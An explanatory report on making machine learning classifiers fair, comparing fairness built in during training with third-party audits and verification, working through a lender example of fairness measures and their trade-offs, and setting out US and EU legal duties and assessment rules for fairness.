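# Building Fairness into Machine Learning Models and Having It Verified by Third Parties

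## Two ways to show that a model is fair

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from an inspector. There are two ways to show that such a model treats groups fairly. The first is built-in fairness, in which the developer makes the model satisfy a stated fairness measure by changing its training data, training or decision thresholds. The second is third-party verification, which is either a check of the model's fairness by a party that neither built nor uses it, or a proof of fairness that such a party can check. Both compare people's outcomes by a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, but they yield different evidence.

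### How a classifier can disadvantage a group

Most of these models are classifiers, which use recorded facts about a person to predict something unknown, such as whether that person will repay a loan. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes how to build one. A learning algorithm receives past examples, each a pair (x, y), where x is a borrower's characteristics and y is whether the borrower repaid. From these pairs it builds a score r(x) that estimates the chance of repayment, and the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t.

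The classifier's patterns and faults both come from the records, not from a rule anyone wrote about groups. If y records what loan officers decided rather than what borrowers later did, the classifier learns to imitate the officers, including their prejudices. If few of the past loans went to one group, the scores of its members can be less accurate.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) explains that deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs is not enough to make it fair, because other data often carry the same information, a problem known as redundant encoding. In an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a bank trains a model on twenty years of loans with no record of skin colour. If postcode correlates with racial origin, the model can still disadvantage applicants along racial lines.

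A name on a CV may reveal a person's gender by itself, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of features, such as a browsing history, can do so too. Features that are only weakly related to the group can be enough if there are many of them. Suppose two equally large groups differ on each feature by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the features are independent and normally distributed. With k features, the best guess at a person's group is right with probability Φ(0.1√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 54 percent with one feature and 84 percent with a hundred. If a developer removes the group attribute from a classifier that relied on it and trains again, the algorithm can find an essentially equivalent classifier using the remaining features.

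Features that reveal group membership are hard to screen out. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the lender Upstart, describes a yes/no feature that is "no" for everybody outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. An average measure of association can miss such a feature, yet a flexible model can use it to single out exactly those members. Dropping every suspect feature also makes the model less accurate, since a postcode or a long credit history may help predict repayment. Anyone who builds or checks a fair model therefore usually needs to know who belongs to which group, even if the model never receives that information. Lenders rarely have it and mostly estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses.

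### One lender, two routes

Suppose a lender must decide on 1,000 loan applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, where A and B are two values of a protected attribute. The lender trains a classifier on records of earlier loans and will use it to approve or refuse each applicant.

On the first route the lender trains under a fairness constraint. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest error on the past loans. Constrained training adds a condition:

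minimise error(f) on the past loans, subject to gap(f) ≤ ε on the past loans.

The gap might be the difference between the two groups' approval rates. The tolerance ε is the largest gap the lender accepts as fair, and the lender sets it before any test. If training succeeds, the lender can truthfully state that the gap on the past loans is at most ε, but this statement does not cover the 1,000 applicants.

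A model that is fair on its training data may be less fair to new people. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary training and three methods that penalise unfairness on COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, with gender as the protected attribute. All four showed a noticeable gap between fairness on the training data and fairness on new data, and the gap was largest when there were few training examples. Some of the fairness methods narrowed the gap slightly, while others widened it, in some cases to double that of ordinary training. A method that widens the gap can still produce a model that is fairer on new data than one trained without a penalty. But because fairness measured on the training data tends to overstate fairness on new data, it is not enough evidence on its own.

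The discrepancy can be larger when one group is small. Laakom and colleagues derive a bound on it that grows with 1/(n₀+2) + 1/(n₁+2), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of training examples in each group. For 10,000 loans split nine to one, that sum is about 2.8 times as large as for an even split.

New applicants may also differ from old borrowers. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports experiments on US census data in which a classifier with equal selection rates across groups (the share of each group that receives the favourable decision) in 2014 kept them equal on data from 2015 to 2018. Moving models between states gave unpredictable results. A change in the mix of groups alone does not affect this measure. The formulas in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) imply that a group's selection rate stays the same if the characteristics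 of the people within it stay the same overall. Selection rates can become unequal when those characteristics change, for example because the lender begins to advertise in a poorer region.

Some built-in guarantees hold beyond the training data. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) presents a method for training neural networks that are provably individually fair for every possible input. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions, whatever their group. A separate verification program confirms this property at the start of training. The guarantee also covers new applicants, but it doesn't constrain each group's approval rate. A model that ignores ethnicity gives the same decision to two people who differ only in ethnicity, yet it may still refuse most of group B because of their postcodes.

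The second way is to have an outside auditor test the finished model, which the lender can train however it likes. The auditor chooses a set of test cases, called the audit set, and compares the model's results across groups. Black-box access can be enough for this, meaning that the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's parameters or training data. If the audit set is the 1,000 applicants, the measured gap is exact for them and an estimate for everyone else the lender will judge. If they are a random sample of the lender's applicants, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference in approval rates can reach about six percentage points either way. This margin matters because researchers typically define group fairness on a population and not on a fixed test set, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial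 Optimization*.

An audit result also applies to only one version of a system at one time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls it "a dated claim". In September 2025, Facchini had four commercial language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access path that the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about 80 percent of its original size. The bias ran in the same direction in every run, including those on successor models, so the old audit was still informative about the kind of problem but not a reliable measure of its extent.

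A lender that runs its own model decides when the model changes, but a change can still make an earlier audit out of date. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* observes that such systems often keep adapting as new users add to the training data, so they have to be checked again against the criteria they met at design. A second audit may also reach a different verdict by chance. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) holds the models fixed, repeats the audit independently and checks the conclusions against known or numerically approximated changes in the population. This check distinguishes correct, incorrect and inconclusive outcomes, and shows when a procedure produces more conclusive results but also more errors.

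### Who checks, and what they issue

*Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies checks by the checker's relation to the product. The lender's own analysts perform a first-party check when they test the model. So does a consultant who acts for the lender and under its control, even if the lender doesn't employ them. Another bank that tests the model before buying it performs a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the model. A third-party check is performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the model.

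Writers on AI audits define these parties differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes anyone under contract to the developer, including the big consulting firms, as a second party, and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer.

| Who checks the lender's model | ISO/IEC | *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's own analysts | First party | First party |
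| A consultant under the lender's control | First party | Second party |
| An audit firm the lender pays but does not control | Third party | Second party |
| A university researcher with no contract and no user interest | Third party | Third party |

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) counts "ostensibly independent" auditors hired for the job as third parties, but notes that being paid as contractors may disqualify their work as external oversight. ISO/IEC classes regulators that protect consumers as second parties because they represent users' interests, even though they neither build nor use the lender's model. Readers therefore learn little from the words "third-party audit" on a report until they know who hired the auditor and who could overrule the findings.

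Checkers also differ in what they produce. In an audit, the auditor gathers information about the model and objectively evaluates how far it meets requirements set beforehand. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also requires formal access to the system and a stated outcome, such as pass or fail. By that standard, a journalist who submits invented applications through the lender's website to probe the system is doing useful outside testing, but not an audit.

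In ISO/IEC terms, a certificate is an independent body's statement that a product has met the requirements. A provider who states the same thing about its own product issues a declaration. The issuer can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and a certificate carries no legal guarantee by itself. Computer scientists use the word more strictly. Vidal and Ferry define auditing as searching for a case that violates the fairness criterion, and verification as trying to prove that no such case exists within a stated domain. A successful proof yields a certificate, but an audit that finds no violation does not, because it doesn't prove that none exists.

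A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Fairness* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel, 2023) uses these proofs to let anyone confirm a published fairness figure from encrypted records. The scheme assumes that the model's owner supplies the data honestly. A lender that altered its repayment records before encrypting them could obtain a valid proof of a false fairness figure.

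### The case for each route

Those who favour building fairness in argue that a constraint can keep a model from causing harm, whereas an audit of a model already in use can only find harm that applicants have begun to suffer. The developer also holds the training data, parameters and thresholds, and can change any of them. Vidal and Ferry add that on many tasks, several models predict almost equally well but differ in fairness, so a developer can often pick a fairer one with little loss of accuracy. An outside auditor usually sees only the model the developer picked. Auditors who test before launch can find problems before applicants are harmed, but they still lack the developer's access.

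Supporters of outside checks focus on whether the people who need to believe a fairness result will do so. Toreini and colleagues argue that it matters who computes a fairness figure and whether others can verify it, and they find that figures computed by a system's owner lack independence. A refused applicant in group B who already distrusts the lender gains little from the lender's own assurance that its model is fair.

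Independent auditors tend to get less access, because companies cite trade secrets and privacy when they refuse to open their models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and measured how accurately a simulated auditor could estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. More queries and computing power helped more than seeing the model's internals. In a second experiment, the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and there access was decisive. If this holds for larger models, an outside auditor who can only query a lender's model can measure its fairness well when the lender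 is honest, but is poorly placed to catch a lender who cheats.

The lender can take both routes by training the model under a constraint and then handing it to an auditor who applies the same measure and tolerance. The lender can also use audit findings in training. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that searches for pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute and receive different decisions, and then adds such cases to the training data.

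Passing at one stage does not imply passing at the other. The constrained model can fail the audit because the 1,000 applicants differ from the earlier borrowers, because chance widened the gap in the sample, or because the auditor chose another fairness measure. When the groups repay at different rates, some fairness measures cannot all be satisfied at once. A model that the lender trained without a constraint can also pass the audit because groups A and B happened to have similar credit histories in that audit set, which may not be true of the next 1,000 applicants.

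A lender could also show the auditor one model and use another. *Blind Justice* (2018) treats detecting this as a separate task from training and certification. A rejected applicant can challenge the decision, and the regulator and the lender then check whether the certified model gives the same answer for that applicant's data.

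## Choosing a fairness measure and a tolerance

A lender training a model to be fair and an auditor testing it both need a formula for the gap between groups and a limit on its size. The same decisions can pass under one common formula and fail under another. The table splits the lender's 1,000 applicants by group, by the model's decision and by whether they would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
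| Would repay, approved | 240 | 96 |
| Would repay, refused | 60 | 24 |
| Would not repay, approved | 60 | 56 |
| Would not repay, refused | 240 | 224 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

### The measures and the data they need

Let G be an applicant's group, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and D = 1 if the model approves. P(D = 1 | G = A) is then the share of group A that the model approves. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

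P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

The model approves 300 of the 600 applicants in group A (50 percent) and 152 of the 400 in group B (38 percent). An auditor can report this as a difference of 12 percentage points or as an impact ratio of 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. The two measures can rank disparities differently. Approval rates of 90 and 78 percent are also 12 points apart, but their ratio is 0.87. Rates of 3 and 2 percent are only one point apart, but their ratio is 0.67.

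Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio also changes if the auditor counts refusals instead of approvals. If a lender approves 95 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the second group's refusal rate is twice the first's.

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay. It requires the same true positive rate (TPR) in each group:

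P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would not repay (Y = 0), whose approval rate is the false positive rate (FPR). The lender's model meets both conditions exactly. It approves 80 percent of those who would repay (240 of 300 and 96 of 120) and 20 percent of those who would not (60 of 300 and 56 of 280).

Predictive parity starts from the approved applicants and compares how many of them repay, a share known as the positive predictive value (PPV):

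P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Here the model fails, with 240 of 300 in group A (80 percent) against 96 of 152 in group B (63 percent).

Calibration applies to the score S that the model produces before the lender sets a threshold. For every value s, people with that score should repay equally often in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B).

A stricter version of calibration also requires the share of people with score s who repay to equal s, so that 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 repay. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If group B's approved applicants cluster just above the approval threshold and group A's lie well above it, a smaller share of group B's will repay.

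An auditor can compute demographic parity from each person's group and decision alone. Equal opportunity and equalised odds also require the true outcome, as Toreini and colleagues set out, but a real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Predictive parity requires outcomes only for approved applicants, so the lender can compute it once their loans have been repaid or defaulted. Calibration requires scores as well as outcomes, and the lender can confirm it from its own records only for applicants who scored above the approval threshold.

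### Why the measures conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay. In a group of N people, the model approves p × TPR × N who would repay and (1 − p) × FPR × N who would not. By the definition of PPV, the second number divided by the first equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to show that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that never approves anyone who would default.

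The lender's base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Suppose it wants a PPV of 80 percent in both groups and keeps the TPR at 80 percent. Under the equation, group B's FPR must then be 8.6 percent, so the model could approve only 24 of the 280 group B applicants who would not repay, instead of 56. Group B's approval rate would fall to 30 percent and the impact ratio to 0.60.

Equalised odds also conflicts with demographic parity. A group's selection rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the lender, this difference is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate.

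Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They combined the strict form of calibration with two balance conditions, which require both groups to have the same average score among people who would repay and the same average score among people who would not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof holds for any method of scoring, including human judgement.

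The conflict had already surfaced in a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. At those rates, even a tool with equal PPV and TPR for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

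The base rates deserve scrutiny. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, so heavier policing of one group could raise its measured rate even if the groups behaved the same way.

### Where the four-fifths rule comes from and where it stands

An impact ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

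The same paragraph contains exceptions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance, or if special recruiting made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual.

The exceptions matter because the ratio does not reflect sample size. If an employer selects 30 of 60 applicants from one group and 15 of 40 from another, the ratio is 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. With 100,000 applicants split in the same proportion, chance would not easily explain a difference between selection rates of 50 and 49 percent, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap important.

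Watkins and colleagues argue that failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and also consider what caused the gap and whether the practice serves a business need. Fairness researchers often call the ratio of selection rates "disparate impact", and a common definition divides by the majority group's rate instead of the highest rate. If the majority is selected less often, that ratio exceeds one, and a check for low ratios misses the disadvantage.

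The rule's official standing is now in doubt. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 9, 2026 opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. Its detailed objections concern the duty to validate selection procedures and a related set of affirmative-action guidelines, not the four-fifths calculation. It still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders dispute the opinion. They argue that it relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and that the Supreme Court has long seen no conflict between claims based on unequal effects and claims of intentional discrimination.

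Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations effective July 31, according to *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* by NT Lakis, who expects little practical effect on private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review. The final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but the EEOC had not issued it when that article was written. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines even if the EEOC rescinds them.

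The rule covers employment, so it never directly applied to the lender. US credit regulation had its own test for unequal effects, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abolished it from July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change on October 29. The lender and its auditor can still adopt 0.8 as a benchmark, but they have to defend the choice themselves.

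### Individuals and subgroups

Group measures are averages, so they can miss unfairness to a particular person. Individual fairness addresses this. In the version from *Fairness Through Awareness*, the approval chances of two applicants, x and x′, may differ by no more than the distance d between them, which measures how dissimilar they are:

|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

The hard part is choosing the distance d. Someone has to decide whether an applicant with a steady job and a short credit history resembles one with irregular work and a long history. Two auditors who choose different distances can reach different verdicts on the same model. The 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs, and satisfactory results on the pairs an auditor checks do not guarantee satisfactory results on the rest. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing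 can change how we understand*, consider such measures useful for exploring specific cases but hard to generalise to an audit of a whole model.

Counterfactual fairness asks whether an applicant would have received the same decision as a member of the other group. If D(A) and D(B) are the decisions that a given applicant from group B would receive as a member of each group, the condition is

P(D(A) = 1 | x, G = B) = P(D(B) = 1 | x, G = B).

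An auditor with black-box access can change the group entry on an application and resubmit it. But a person who had grown up in the other group might also have a different postcode, school or income. The auditor needs a causal model to say which of these would change, and cannot derive one from query results alone.

Field experiments come closest to an answer, because the researchers control the applications. In *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, Sariola (2025) used data from a US hiring experiment that held everything but age constant. The callback rate was 4.66 percent lower for older applicants than for younger ones. Sariola and colleagues then altered the data so that one subgroup was better qualified. Popular methods for equalising outcomes then created discrimination, because they treated a real difference in qualifications as bias. Few auditors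 have data of this kind, and Sariola names the shortage as a central obstacle.

Comparing whole groups can also hide differences between subgroups. Suppose each of the lender's groups is half men and half women, and the model approves applicants as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 of 300 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Group B | 46 of 200 (23%) | 106 of 200 (53%) |
| Both groups | 226 of 500 (45%) | 226 of 500 (45%) |

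Demographic parity by sex holds exactly, yet women in group B have an impact ratio of 0.38 against women in group A. An auditor who checked sex and group separately would find only the 0.76 ratio between the groups. Checking every combination would reveal the larger gap, but five yes/no attributes make 32 subgroups, with about 31 of the lender's applicants in each, too few for reliable estimates. Brookings also warns that a model with several protected attributes may not satisfy any fairness criterion.

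Splitting the data can also make a gap disappear. Suppose the model approves 70 percent of higher-income applicants and 30 percent of lower-income applicants in both groups, and half of group A but a fifth of group B has a higher income. The overall approval rates are then 50 percent for group A and 38 percent for group B, as in the example. Conditional demographic disparity averages the gaps within income bands, so it would be zero here. Whether that clears the lender depends on whether income is a legitimate reason for refusal, which cannot be determined from the calculation.

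### Lending, hiring and medical triage

There is a good case for equal opportunity in lending, because a refusal most obviously harms people who would have repaid. But the measure doesn't cover applicants who would default, and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the lender. In the example, 37 percent of group B's approved applicants would default, against 20 percent of group A's. A lender worried about that would also look at predictive parity. Calibration matters too because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people who use the scores have an incentive to treat the groups differently if the same score means a different risk in each.

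Hiring is harder to judge by outcomes. An employer rarely finds out how rejected candidates would have performed, and its ratings of the people it hired may reflect a manager's prejudice. Demographic parity avoids both problems because it compares only selection rates, and Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions. But equal selection rates can hide a stricter standard for one group. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company with such a poor reputation for hiring women that only strong female candidates apply. If it accepts the same share of women as of men, a model trained on its decisions learns a stricter standard for women but shows no gap in selection rates. They also note that an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates satisfies demographic parity.

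In medical triage, demographic parity is usually a poor choice because need can differ between groups. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 1,000 patients in one group and 20 of 1,000 in another, and a hospital marks 60 patients in each as urgent. This satisfies demographic parity, but the hospital misses at least 40 sick patients in the first group and gives priority to at least 40 healthy ones in the second. Equal opportunity fits better, since it gives sick patients in both groups the same chance of urgent care. If doctors read the score as a probability when they choose a treatment, calibration matters too.

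### Fixing the tolerance

A tolerance applies to one measure, expressed either as a difference or as a ratio. The lender's approval rates fail a minimum ratio of 0.8 but would pass a limit of 15 percentage points on the gap between groups. Anyone who picks the limit after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the model meets. The lender should therefore record the measure, the groups, the outcome it counts as favourable and the tolerance before the test. Brookings recommends that several stakeholders, including users, help choose the measure, ideally before release. The same reasoning applies to the tolerance.

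One way to choose a tolerance is to work out how much a gap would harm people. Chouldechova does this for a simple sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants receive the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, one group's average penalty exceeds the other's by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. The same arithmetic works for loans. If creditworthy applicants refused by the lender pay $600 more elsewhere, a gap of five percentage points in true positive rates costs creditworthy members of the worse-off group an extra $30 each on average. The lender can then argue about whether $30 is acceptable, which is easier than arguing about five points in the abstract.

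The number of cases sets a practical lower limit, because an auditor cannot confirm a tolerance much narrower than the margin of error.

Strict tolerances on several measures at once may be impossible to meet. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even a score that only nearly satisfies all three of their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. If the lender keeps equalised odds exact and wants approval rates within five points of each other, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The current difference is 0.60, so the new model would be much worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

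### When the builder and the auditor use different measures

Suppose the lender trained its model for equalised odds and reports a gap of zero, while the auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.76 and a failed four-fifths test. Both reports are accurate, and a larger audit set would not reconcile them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement when they applied to one public income dataset the criteria of two popular fairness toolkits and of New York City's hiring-audit law, which relies on impact ratios.

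With a modest tolerance, a model can sometimes pass both the impact ratio test and equalised odds. If the lender approved eight more applicants in group B, the approval rate there would reach 40 percent and the impact ratio exactly 0.80, which passes. If three of the eight repaid, group B's true positive rate would rise to 82.5 percent and its false positive rate to 21.8 percent, so equalised odds would still hold within three points. The gap in predictive parity would widen slightly, with 62 percent of group B's approved applicants repaying against 80 percent in group A.

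A developer who adjusts a model to pass an auditor's test may also run a legal risk in the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral-looking change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. The opinion concerns employers, and courts may not accept it. Still, it means that if a company uses a model for hiring, its records of why it chose a fairness measure and why it changed the model could become evidence in a lawsuit.

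## Who is responsible for fairness and who checks it

In the EU, two laws determine who is responsible for the gap between the lender's 50 and 38 percent approval rates. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The AI Act puts duties on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A lender that builds its own model is all three. If the lender buys a scoring model instead, the software company is the provider. If that company also runs the model on the lender's data, it is usually a processor as well, which means it handles personal data on the controller's behalf.

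Auditors, regulators and uninvited outsiders may also check the model. They differ in what they can see, who pays them and what they risk.

| Role | What it must do | What it can see | Who pays it | What it is liable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Comply with data protection law and be able to prove it | All its records on applicants | Its own business | Fines and damages |
| Processor | Follow the controller's documented instructions | The data the controller passes on | The controller | Its own breaches |
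| Provider | Build, document and assess the system | Training data, code and test results | Its customers or its own business | Fines under the AI Act |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions for use and oversee the system | Inputs, outputs and instructions | Its own business | Fines, and claims from applicants |
| Internal auditor | What the employer assigns | Potentially everything | The employer | Mostly its duties to the employer |
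| Contracted auditor | What the contract and any audit law require | What the client or the law allows | Usually the client | Breach of contract, sometimes false assurance |
| Regulator | Enforce the law | What it can legally demand | Mostly the public | Its decisions are open to challenge in court |
| Journalist or researcher | Nothing | Outputs, public records and leaks | An employer or funder | Possible claims over privacy, contract or computer misuse |

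### What the controller must be able to prove

Article 5 of the GDPR lists principles for handling personal data, including that processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following these principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance". If a regulator asks about the model, the lender has to produce evidence. Useful records would include its reasons for using each kind of data, the fairness measure and tolerance it chose, the test results and what it changed in response. "Fair" is a broad legal standard that the GDPR doesn't tie to any formula, so an impact ratio above 0.8 would not be enough by itself to show compliance.

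Hiring an auditor doesn't transfer this duty, which belongs to whoever decides why and how to use the data. The lender still makes those decisions after the audit. It can show the audit report to a regulator as evidence. If the auditor tested an outdated version or relied on wrong figures, the lender remains answerable, though it may be able to recover its losses from the auditor. A contract that makes the auditor "responsible for fairness" can support such a claim, but it doesn't bind the regulator or a refused applicant.

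An auditor that handles applicants' records for the lender may be a processor under the GDPR. Article 28 then requires a contract that limits the auditor to the lender's documented instructions. A processor is liable for damage if it breaks its duties under the GDPR or departs from lawful instructions. It becomes a controller if it starts to decide what the data are for. Fines for violating the principles in Article 5 can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

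### Providers and deployers

The AI Act classifies models that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many used in hiring, education and public services. The provider of such a model must examine its data for likely bias, document how the model works, run a quality management system and monitor the model after launch. Article 4a lets the provider process special category data for bias checks under strict conditions.

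The deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. A lender that scores individuals must assess the model's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows the lender to reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment.

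A deployer can become the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. A lender that buys a model and retrains it to narrow the gap between groups A and B could take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

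Either party can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Some providers may do this themselves, while others need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to do these assessments. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43*, which explains the choice of procedure, with the dates and product rules from Regulation 2026/1744.

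| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and the other stand-alone uses in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies recognised EU standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
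| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, if the product rules make it high-risk | Whoever the product rules require, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

The lender may therefore assess its own credit model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements and checks its design and development process. The lender could complete every step even if its model had an impact ratio of 0.76, because the Act sets no numerical limit on differences between groups. It would have to justify in its documentation how it handled bias, but no outsider would need to read that documentation before launch.

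Another weakness of self-assessment, according to Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, is that it involves only a single check of a provider's quality management system, whereas a notified body keeps that system under surveillance and can run further tests. This matters because a model can become more biased after launch, for example when a lender retrains it on repayment data that comes only from applicants the model approved. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a professional stake in outside assessment, but the Act clearly sets out this difference in procedure.

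The law lets the Commission extend outside assessment to credit, hiring and the other self-assessed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

For AI in products, the original Act sometimes let assessors examine the system without examining the company's quality management. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's proposed amendment could create the opposite problem, with assessors checking the company but not testing the system. The final regulation requires assessment of the quality management system and keeps the provisions on technical documentation and testing.

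The product rules also leave a gap for custom-made medical devices. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment, and most custom-made devices are exempt, even in classes that the medical rules treat as dangerous. AI used as a safety component in such a device can therefore fall outside the high-risk requirements. Some manufacturers can also avoid a notified body if they apply recognised standards that cover both the AI Act's requirements and those for the product.

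### What the new dates mean for existing models

The EU had planned to apply the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They kept an exemption for systems already in use. If the lender puts its model into service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

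This gives the lender a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning the model, even if a redesign would make it fairer. The GDPR and anti-discrimination law apply throughout, so even with the exemption, the lender must not use a discriminatory model and must demonstrate that it complies with data protection law.

### Liability in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's conformity assessment. Companies there are accountable mainly under discrimination law, and federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing cases of unequal effects where they can't show intent. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority. The 2026 Justice Department opinion and the change to federal credit rules went further.

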